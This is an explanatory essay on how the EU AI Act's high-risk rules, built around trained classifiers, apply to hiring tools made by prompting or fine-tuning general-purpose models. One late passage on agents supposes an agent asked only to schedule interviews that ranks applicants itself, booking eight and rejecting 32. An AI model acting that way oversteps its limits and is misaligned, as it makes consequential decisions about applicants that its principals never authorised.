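# How risk-based AI rules written for trained classifiers apply to prompted general-purpose models

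## Trained classifiers, prompted models and the rules for high-risk AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are, bans a few uses, leaves most unregulated, and puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it has a safety role in a regulated product such as a medical device. The company that builds a high-risk system must control the quality of the data used to develop it, declare how accurate it is, and document how it works. In the United States, rules on hiring, bank models and medical devices partly overlap with the Act.

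Duties like these suit a developer that trains one model for one task on data it holds. That was the usual way to build such a system in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the Act. Since then, many companies have started renting another company's large model and steering it with written instructions. The resulting system can do the same job and falls into the same legal category, but much of what the duties refer to is either missing or held by another company.

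Two imaginary employers, Firm A and Firm B, illustrate the difference. Both receive more job applications than their recruiters can read and want software to pick out the CVs worth a closer look.

### Firm A trains a classifier

Firm A builds a task-specific classifier, a model trained on labelled data to give one kind of output, in this case "invite" or "reject". Suppose the firm starts with its own records of 20,000 past applications, which include whether a recruiter invited each applicant to an interview. That decision becomes the label, $y$, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. An engineer then turns each CV into a list of numbers, $x$, for details such as years of experience or whether the applicant has a certain qualification.

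Next the engineer splits the records, perhaps into 14,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. In the simplest kind of classifier, the estimated probability of an invitation is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the model's parameters. Training means searching for the values that make the average of

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

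as small as possible over the training set. The quantity is large when the model is confident and wrong. A neural network has far more parameters, but the routine is the same. The validation set serves for choices that training does not settle, such as how high $p$ must be before the software recommends an invitation. The engineer keeps the test set aside until the end, so that it shows how the classifier does on CVs that had no part in building it.

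Suppose recruiters had invited 600 of the 3,000 applicants in the test set. The classifier picks 500 people, 400 of whom are among those 600. It has made 300 errors (100 unwanted invitations and 200 missed candidates), so its accuracy is 90%. That figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because a program that rejected everybody would score 80%. These figures also measure only agreement with Firm A's past recruiters. If the recruiters tended to pass over people with career breaks, a classifier that does the same will score higher.

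Even so, Firm A can open every file, so it can trace where each label came from, count the applicants in each age group and run the test again. After training, the same CV gets the same score until Firm A retrains the model or changes the software around it.

### Firm B prompts a general-purpose model

Firm B uses a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data and can do many tasks. Researchers also call this a foundation model, a term that dates from 2021. Before then, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), definitions of an AI model mostly centered on a specific task.

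The developer of such a model first trains it on a pre-training corpus, a very large body of text and other data, typically by having it predict the next piece of text. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The corpus is not labelled "invite" or "reject". Further training then makes the model better at following instructions. The resulting model assigns probabilities to possible outputs for a given input, written $p_\theta(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Any adaptation Firm B might make changes either the input or $\theta$.

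Prompting, or steering the model with written instructions or examples in its input, takes the least work. Firm B writes a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the job description and a batch of CVs. In it, Firm B instructs the model to rank the ten best applicants and give a reason for each. Firm B sends the filled-in template to the model company's servers and receives a ranked shortlist. It has fitted no parameters, may have no past hiring decisions to train on, and could have the tool running the same day.

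Firm B can also put worked examples in the prompt, such as five old CVs with a good recruiter's ranking of them. These examples look like labelled training data and shift the output, but they leave $\theta$ unchanged, and their effect ends as soon as someone deletes them from the template.

Retrieval also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it adds a search step. When the system is used, a program fetches documents, such as the firm's description of its job grades, and adds the most relevant passages to the input. If a colleague edits one of these documents, the shortlist can change even though the template and the model have not.

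Fine-tuning is different in kind, since it is further training. In full fine-tuning every parameter can move, so $\theta$ becomes some new $\theta'$. Low-rank fine-tuning is a lighter version. It leaves a large table of weights $W$ frozen and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or roughly 0.4% as many. Removing $BA$ restores the original model. With either form of fine-tuning, the firm has a training set that it chose and can inspect, like Firm A's. But the model was also trained on the pre-training corpus, which none of these methods alters, though fine-tuning can override some of what the model learned from it.

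The outputs differ too. Firm A's classifier scores each CV by itself, while Firm B's model takes in a batch, so an applicant's rank can depend on who else is in the batch and even on the order of the CVs. Such models also usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same batch may produce different rankings. The model company can also replace the model whenever its contract with Firm B allows.

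### One use, two tracks of duties

None of this affects whether the tools are high-risk, because that depends on what a system is used for, whatever the technique. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. We assume for now that each firm is the provider of its own tool.

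The high-risk track then applies to both. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, and the seven articles after it hold the content:

- Article 9: a risk management process over the system's whole life
- Article 10: the quality and governance of training, validation and testing data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logs
- Article 13: instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system
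- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the accuracy figures declared in the instructions

Before a system goes on the market or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Providers of hiring tools do this check themselves.

Chapter V of the Act separately regulates the company that made the model. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) summarises the basic duties in Article 53: technical documentation of the model, information for developers who build on it, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the training data summary. Companies that make the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic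 risk, which the Act presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

The line between the tracks follows the distinction between a model and a system. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that Chapter V is about models while the rest of the Act is about systems. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) arranges the terms in a grid, with models and systems on one axis and specific and general purpose on the other. Firm A has a specific-purpose model inside a specific-purpose system. Firm B's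 system is also specific-purpose but contains a general-purpose model. This makes Firm B a downstream provider, meaning a provider whose system is built on an AI model, in this case another company's.

So Firm B must meet the same requirements in Articles 8 to 15 as Firm A. The model company must provide documentation and some information about its data. Chapter V does not require it to show that its model ranks job applicants accurately or without discrimination, and it may never have tried to do so.

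### Why the 2021 proposal needed a second track

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. It took its conformity assessment from EU product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted. Under that law, the manufacturer of a product such as a toy or lift decides what it is for, checks it against the requirements for that kind of product, and is responsible for all of it, including parts bought from other companies. The proposal likewise gave each AI system an intended purpose, which determined its risk category. The company that finished the system was responsible for meeting the requirements, and its contracts with suppliers determined how much they had to help.

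General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme. Their developer may have no particular use in mind to check against the list of high-risk uses, and the company that chooses a use took no part in training the model. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, called the draft "a poor fit for foundation models" because it assumed products with one well-defined purpose, whereas anyone could adapt a foundation model to many uses, each with its own risks.

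EU governments had begun to address general-purpose AI before most people had heard of ChatGPT, which usually gets the credit for forcing the change. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) already had provisions for general-purpose AI that someone later builds into a high-risk system. Governments had run into the problem while working out who is responsible for a component. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. In March of that year, Madiega (2023), of the European Parliament's research service, described such tools as quickly transforming how people build AI systems.

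The Council would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to a later implementing act. In June 2023, the Parliament instead proposed duties for the makers of foundation models, including risk management, data governance, performance testing and documentation. Bruegel considered this a step forward but too burdensome for small developers, and suggested applying the full set of duties only to models of systemic importance.

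The final Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, places duties on models, as the Parliament wanted, and has two tiers, much as Bruegel had suggested. Every general-purpose model needs documentation unless the open-source exemption applies, but only those in the systemic tier need risk management. The final Act dropped the Parliament's data-governance duty for foundation models, which left Article 10, part of the rules for high-risk AI, as its main rule on the quality of training data. Article 10 is addressed to companies in the position of Firm A and Firm B.

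### The Digital Omnibus and the present timetable

The rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June in its legislative resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. Hiring is a listed use, so the relevant date for Firms A and B is 2 December 2027.

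The duties apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer like Firm A could start using its classifier in November 2027, leave the design alone, and never come under Articles 8 to 15. Firm B's exemption depends on whether rewriting a prompt counts as a change of design.

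The official reason for the delay is that the national authorities and the harmonised standards were not ready in time. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed compliant. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

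Besides moving dates, the Omnibus simplified documentation for smaller companies, widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, and spelled out more of what suppliers must give to the makers of high-risk systems. It also banned AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent. With some exceptions, it made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system. If the model company sold its own CV ranker, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would still supervise Firm B's ranker, which is built on the same model.

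The amended Act separates the two ways of building a system in one place, the new Annex XIV, which has one set of codes for machine learning without generative or general-purpose AI and another for systems based on general-purpose models. The codes only describe which technologies a notified body, an independent organisation that carries out conformity assessments, is competent to assess. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently need assessment by a notified body, so the distinction has no effect on a hiring tool. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 8, 9 and 12 to 15 unchanged.

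In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus, arguing that the Act's real difficulties are "not a matter of dates, but of design". Standards are unfinished, and because they have to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, a standard that works in healthcare may mean little in policing. Qualified notified bodies are scarce. Few developers outside the leading laboratories can tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold. In her view, a company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

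The one standard published since Raposo wrote does little to address her complaint. Hiring tools need no notified body, so for them the part of her complaint that matters is the lack of standards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* approaches the law from the opposite position, objecting that the EU reopened safeguards before they applied, but it too wanted timely work on standards, rather than reopening the safeguards. Raposo's list of design faults does not include the mismatch between how Firm A and Firm B build their systems. Finished standards would help with that mismatch only if their drafters had systems like Firm B's in mind.

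### Five assumptions behind the duties

The mismatch comes down to five assumptions, all of them true of Firm A.

| Assumption | Where it matters in the Act | Firm A's classifier | Firm B's prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purpose | Risk category, Articles 8 and 9 | Sorts CVs and does nothing else | Can do many tasks; the prompt narrows it to one |
| Data in hand | Article 10 | Firm A holds all the training, validation and test data | The model company holds the pre-training corpus; Firm B has CVs and a template |
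| One measurable output | Article 15 | "Invite" or "reject", with a past decision to compare | A ranking with written reasons, and often no single right answer |
| One developer | Article 11 | Firm A carried out every step | The model company trained the model; Firm B wrote the prompt |
| A stable model | Conformity assessment | Changes when Firm A retrains it | Can change with a new model version, an edited prompt or a different document |

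## Intended purpose, and who becomes responsible when a prompt sets it

The Act's other tests depend on the assumption that a system has one purpose. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for it is the provider's written instructions, advertising, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses the intended purpose and sets it out in writing, and neither the software's capabilities nor its actual use determines it. The Act calls a use that the provider did not intend but could have expected reasonably foreseeable misuse.

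Firm A might write that its classifier "sorts applications for sales jobs in our German shops, for review by a recruiter". Because that is a listed use, this description makes the classifier high-risk. Firm A's later duties also depend on the description. In its risk management, the firm must consider what could go wrong when recruiters use the classifier this way and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The data must represent the people who apply for these jobs. The classifier must be accurate enough for the stated use, and the conformity assessment covers only that use. If managers then used the same classifier to sort applications for accounting jobs, they could infer very little from the 90% accuracy figure.

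### Why a general-purpose model has no single purpose

Nobody could write such a sentence about the model that Firm B rents, because its developer left the choice of use to customers. Two examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show that this choice can determine whether a tool is high-risk. A tool that compares a CV with a job advert and advises the applicant on improving the CV falls outside the high-risk list. A tool that makes much the same comparison for a recruiter and rates how well the applicant fits is high-risk, even though one model could do both jobs from the same two documents.

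Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" for systems, not models, so strictly speaking the model has none. But the model company usually also sells a chat assistant built on the model. The assistant is a general-purpose AI system under the Act, so it needs an intended purpose, which the company can describe as broadly or as narrowly as it likes.

### How a prompt makes Firm B a provider

Under Article 25(1), a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system that someone else has already put on the market if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Under point (c), it also takes on those duties if it changes the intended purpose of a marketed system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

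*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies point (c) to a company very similar to Firm B.

1. There must be a system on the market that is not classified as high-risk. Suppose the model company sells a chat assistant for office work, lets customers reach it through a programming interface, and rules out hiring decisions.
2. Someone must change the intended purpose of that system. Firm B does so when it writes its ranking template and gives the result to its recruiters as a tool.
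3. The new purpose must be a high-risk one. Point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
4. No exemption may apply. Article 6(3) exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares the ground for an assessment. The European Commission does not count ranking as a narrow procedural task. The exemptions are also closed to any system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work.
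5. Firm B is now the provider of a high-risk system, and Articles 8 to 15 apply to it.

Leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not change this for Firm B, because in the European Commission's view, human involvement does not alter a system's intended purpose. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" to recruiters who are free to overrule it. It also does not matter that Firm B sells nothing, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

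The model's parameters have stayed the same throughout. As Schnurr points out, the legal trigger is the change of purpose. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. With a prompted model, changing one sentence in the template might be enough to move the tool from exempt to high-risk.

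If Firm B rents access to a bare model, there may be no earlier system whose purpose it could change. Firm B would then be a provider under the ordinary definition, with the same duties as if it had changed an existing system's purpose.

The other complication is that the definitions are circular. Intended purpose means what the provider intends, but Firm B is not a provider until it has changed the intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) avoids this by treating the user of a multi-purpose tool as the one who defines its purpose. That works for Firm B, because its template is in effect a set of written instructions for one use, but it works less well for people who write nothing down.

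### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

If Firm B fine-tunes the model, it may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties under Chapter V. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, as Schnurr summarises them, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, regardless of its intended purpose. The guidelines give an indicative threshold, under which a company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

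Llama 2 can serve as an example. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the original training took about

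$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. One third of that is $2.8 \times 10^{23}$.

Now suppose Firm B obtains 20,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens. Fine-tuning every parameter on them takes about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (6 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19}$$

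operations, about 11,000 times too few. Low-rank fine-tuning takes fewer still, because the program does not have to work out changes to the frozen weights. To reach the threshold by full fine-tuning, Firm B would need more than 220 million CVs, roughly one for every person with a job in the EU.

Many model companies do not publish how much computation they used to train their models. If Firm B could neither find nor estimate the figure, the guidelines would let it use a fixed threshold instead, which is one third of $10^{23}$ operations for a model without systemic risk. Its fine-tuning would still fall short of that threshold by a factor of about 1,300.

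A company can easily meet one test without meeting the other. One that spent $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations on improving Llama 2's Finnish would be the provider of a modified model, with Chapter V duties limited to the modification, but no high-risk system would exist until someone gave that model a high-risk use. Firm B has a high-risk system but is not the provider of a modified model, and light fine-tuning would not change that. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to the effect on applicants. Fine-tuning on sixty million tokens of past hiring decisions might change most of the names on a shortlist while leaving the model's general abilities much as they were.

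If Firm B did cross the threshold, it probably could not rely on the Act's allowance for models used purely inside a company. Schnurr notes that this allowance, in Recital 97, requires, among other things, that the model not affect people's rights, and a model that ranks job applicants does affect them.

### What the vendor says its assistant is for

The account of Article 25(1)(c) above was based on the assumption that the assistant was not high-risk. That assumption may not hold for many products under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national supervisors are likely to start from the Commission's reading.

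If a vendor presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would, under the draft, treat the vendor as intending those uses too, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. The system would then be high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. Suppose the terms forbid hiring decisions, but a video on the vendor's website shows a recruiter asking the assistant for the strongest applicants. The Commission would consider hiring part of the assistant's intended purpose. To exclude it, the vendor must describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its material.

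DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm thinks the presumption may set a high bar, because many vendors of general-purpose tools mention recruitment or human resources in their marketing.

This could change who is responsible for a tool like Firm B's. Point (c) applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If broad advertising has already made the assistant high-risk, Firm B did not make it so. Firm B may then be only a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system, while the vendor is responsible for the conformity assessment. This assumes that Firm B's tool counts as a use of the vendor's assistant. If it counts as a new system, Firm B is its provider whether or not the assistant was already high-risk.

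The word "classified" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the vendor's own decision, point (c) would apply to Firm B even if the vendor had wrongly decided that its assistant was not high-risk. If it refers to the correct legal position, the vendor would remain responsible despite that mistake. The general part of the draft does not resolve this. According to a footnote there, the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to resolve it.

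Vendors have good reason to exclude high-risk uses thoroughly. A clear ban on turning the assistant into a high-risk system keeps it out of the high-risk class and releases the vendor from the duty in Article 25(2) to cooperate with anyone who ignores the ban. Other duties to share information may remain, and they belong with technical documentation. An employer that ignores a well-drafted ban could therefore take on all the provider's duties with less help in meeting them. Schnurr adds that it is unclear whether a written ban is enough or the vendor must also build in technical safeguards.

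The Commission has not yet settled the text. It extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a 24 November round-up of news about the Act, reports on a different Commission draft but mentions no final classification guidelines. With no sign of a final version, the May draft remains the best guide to the Commission's thinking.

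### Cases where nobody chose the purpose

Firm B made a deliberate choice and wrote it into a template. Many people who use general assistants at work do neither.

Schnurr describes a company that has licensed one general assistant for all its staff and has not set it up for hiring. An HR officer at such a company might read every application herself but ask the assistant for a table of the candidates' degrees and years of experience. Under the draft guidelines, that is probably not a high-risk use, because the European Commission leaves out or exempts tools that organise the information in CVs or display facts without judging anyone. She could also ask which of three candidates suits the job best. The Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, to include qualitative judgements, which need only appreciably influence the decision. The exemption for preparatory work does not cover a recommendation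 about a particular person.

So answering the second question is a high-risk kind of task, but it is hard to tell whose high-risk system performs it. The Commission expects a provider to classify a system before anyone uses it, whereas here the high-risk use begins when an employee types a question. If the vendor advertised the assistant for everything, the vendor may already be the provider of a high-risk system, with the employer as its deployer. If managers know that HR staff compare candidates this way and have come to rely on it, they have arguably given the assistant a new purpose, which would make the employer a provider under point (c). But if the vendor has properly excluded hiring and the managers know nothing, the comparison looks like misuse of a system that is not high-risk, in which case no one owes the high-risk duties. Even the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse would not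 apply, because it covers only systems that are already high-risk.

The draft is not entirely consistent on such cases. In one passage, the European Commission makes intended purpose the only test of whether a system falls under the high-risk list, but in the passages on hiring it considers how much the output influences the decision. DLA Piper describes the result as a test of the system's impact in the particular workplace rather than its stated purpose. The two tests give the same result for Firm B's tool but may differ for the HR officer, where the impact may be real even though nobody stated a purpose.

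A teacher's use of the assistant to draft model answers is easier to classify. In Schnurr's example, university staff use it to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes, which the European Commission limits to evaluation that counts towards a grade or qualification. Drafting a model answer does not evaluate a student, and it requires no personal data, so there is no profiling. The Commission also exempts a tool that generates questions for an educator to use when judging whether a student is ready for a course, because that task is preparatory. By analogy, the teacher's use is probably exempt too, but this is uncertain because the exemption depends on the output having very little effect on the later assessment. If the teacher misses a mistake in the model answer, every student who got that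 question right could lose marks.

Even an exemption needs a provider because, as DLA Piper notes, the provider must document why the system is exempt and register it in an EU database. A teacher is unlikely to do this before asking for a sample solution. If the teacher instead pastes in a student's exam and asks for a mark, the task is clearly high-risk, and it raises the same question about who the provider is as the HR officer's case.

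The hardest case is an agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose 40 people apply for a job and the employer tells an agent to fill eight interview slots. The agent reads the CVs, books the eight applicants who look strongest and rejects the other 32, although nobody asked it to rank anyone. Scheduling interviews is one of the Commission's examples of an exempt task, but only because a scheduler has no part in selecting candidates, and this agent did select them.

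The European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. But the combined actions would still have to serve an intended high-risk purpose. Schnurr concludes that point (c) is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose comes from their own behaviour. The vendor might be responsible if it marketed the agent for every kind of office work. An employer that finds out what the agent is doing and leaves it running has arguably adopted that purpose. Before then, if the vendor excluded hiring, the intended purpose does not settle who is responsible, because no person or company had the intention that the definition requires.

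### How easily should a user become a provider?

Schnurr warns against setting a low threshold for a change of purpose. General assistants are useful because people can apply them to almost anything, so if every prompt that touched on a listed use counted as a change of purpose, many organisations that merely use such assistants would become providers of high-risk systems. That would conflict with the law's aim of matching the burden to the risk. The practical objection seems even stronger, because a small company whose office manager asks an assistant about three CVs cannot realistically produce technical documentation, a risk management process and tested accuracy figures for that question. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, at least some of which would prefer a narrow reading, but this does not invalidate the practical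 objection.

Most of the arguments against a high threshold come from the Commission's draft. Recruitment is the main way into work, and applicants know far less than employers about how the choice is made. The Commission therefore reads the exemptions narrowly, as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An applicant whom an assistant ranks last is no better off if the ranking came from an improvised question instead of a finished product. A high threshold would also be easy to evade. Firm B could replace its template with a memo telling recruiters to type in the same instructions by hand. The shortlists would be just as influential, but Firm B could claim that it had never built a tool.

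Distinguishing the vendor's purpose from the user's resolves part of the dispute. If the vendor's purpose is read broadly, many users would avoid the burden of responsibility, because an employer that uses an assistant already classed as high-risk can remain a deployer. The burden would fall on the vendor, which knows most about the model. But the vendor might respond by banning use of the assistant for hiring, which would put employers that use it for hiring back under point (c).

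For the remaining cases, a sensible test would be whether an organisation has adopted the use as a regular practice. A firm that tells its recruiters to rank applicants with an assistant has chosen a purpose, whether the instruction is in a template or a memo. A single question from one employee would not be enough. This test would cover the deleted template but not the office manager. It would also not cover a recruiter who, against her employer's orders, regularly uses an assistant to rank candidates, so the people she turned down would have to rely on data protection and equality law.

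## Which kind of data prompts, examples and retrieved documents are in law

As the provider of a high-risk system, Firm B must comply with Article 10 on data quality, which covers training, validation and testing data. These are easy to identify at Firm A. Firm B has a prompt template, some old CVs and a folder of personnel documents. Before it can comply, it has to work out which of these, if any, Article 10 covers.

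### Definitions that follow the stages of training

The official definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, classify data by what a developer or a system does with it.

- Training data serves to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters" (point 29).
- Validation data serves to evaluate "the trained AI system" and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process" (point 30). One aim is to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training set. Under point 31, the validation set can be separate or part of the training set, with a "fixed or variable split".
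- Testing data serves for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into use (point 32).
- Input data is data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, from which it produces an output (point 33).

Firm A can match each definition to a file. The 14,000 applications in its training set are training data, because the firm uses them to fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, which are learnable parameters. Its validation set is validation data, because the firm uses it to choose non-learnable parameters. Engineers usually call these hyperparameters, and they include settings such as how many times the program runs through the training set. With a variable split, Firm A might divide its 17,000 training and validation CVs into five parts and use each part in turn for validation. The test set is testing data, and a CV that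 arrives after launch is input data.

The definitions depend on how data is used, so the same CV can change category. A CV that Firm A's classifier scores in March is input data, but it becomes training data if the firm retrains the classifier on it in June.

Of the first three definitions, only that of testing data does not presuppose training. An earlier draft, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, referred to an evaluation of "the trained and validated AI system", but the adopted text refers only to "the AI system". Firm B can therefore have testing data even if it has never trained anything. The Digital Omnibus, published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, left all these definitions unchanged.

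### What depends on the label

Article 10 puts its duties on the provider. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider must keep track of where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it. Its data practices must also cover labelling, cleaning, assumptions about what the data measure, and detecting and correcting biases that could lead to discrimination. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If developing a system involves no training of AI models, these standards apply only to its testing data. It is not obvious whether Firm B's ranker is such a system, since another company did the training.

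Deployers have a lighter duty for input data. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Article 26(4) does not mention errors, gaps or bias. Firm B also owes this duty, because it deploys its own tool. But applicants write their own CVs, so Firm B controls little more than how it collects them and converts them into text. If Firm B sold the tool to a supermarket chain, the chain would owe the duty for whatever data it controlled.

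The data duties don't cover prompts, examples or retrieved documents that fit none of the definitions, but the provider must still manage the system's risks under Article 9 and make the system accurate enough under Article 15.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 only cover which systems are high-risk, so they do not help to decide what kind of data Firm B's materials are. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted at the time that guidance on the duties themselves was to follow. Without that guidance, Firm B has to reason from the wording of the Act.

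### Fine-tuning sets and soft prompts

Fine-tuning data is the easiest to classify. If Firm B adjusts the model's parameters on 20,000 old applications, those applications are training data. Any applications it holds back to decide how many training passes to make are validation data. The same applies to low-rank fine-tuning, where the learnable parameters are in two thin tables, $B$ and $A$.

The definition sets no minimum, so Firm B's applications can be treated as the data that trained the system, although one could object that this is artificial when the training accounts for a tiny share of what the model has learned. Firm B can also govern this data. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) points out that developers usually do not disclose the training data of foundation models, whereas an organisation that fine-tunes a model often controls the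 tuning data directly and can evaluate it more readily. Article 10 works here much as it does for Firm A. Firm B would have to record, for example, that applicants sent in their CVs to get a job rather than to train a model, and look for bias in the recruiters' old decisions.

A soft prompt looks like an ordinary prompt but belongs in the same category as fine-tuning. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors, placed before the rest of the input, that need not correspond to any words. A training program looks for the series $P$ that minimises

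$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid P, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an old application and $y_i$ is the recruiter's decision on it. The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed and only $P$ changes. If $P$ consists of 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the program fits 81,920 numbers.

The definition of training data refers to the learnable parameters of the AI system, and $P$ is part of Firm B's system. This answers the best argument against calling these applications training data, which is that the model itself never changes and $P$ enters through the input like any other prompt. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) likewise groups prompt learning with fine-tuning. It sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model and classes both as a "parametric update". It classes ordinary prompting as "context injection",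 which changes no weights.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Firm B's five old CVs and the recruiter's ranking of them are training data if a program fits a soft prompt to them. When an employee instead pastes them into the template as text, they do not meet the definition of training data, because this fits no parameters. They still influence the model's ranking, as labelled training data would.

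The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues reflects this dual nature. It groups worked examples with retrieval when sorting by mechanism, since neither changes any weights, but with large labelled training sets when sorting by the data required, because both come from "explicit human judgment" and raise similar concerns about the labellers and about which groups the data represent.

The examples should arguably be treated as training data because they do the same job. If the recruiter put everyone with a career break at the bottom, the model may pick up that pattern and apply it to new applicants, much as Firm A's classifier would after training on biased labels. A literal reading also makes Article 10 easy to avoid. Suppose Firm B has 500 past decisions of 1,000 tokens each. Under that reading, they are training data if the firm fine-tunes the model on them, but not if it puts all 500,000 tokens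 into the prompt, which some current models can handle. The records and the people affected are the same in both cases.

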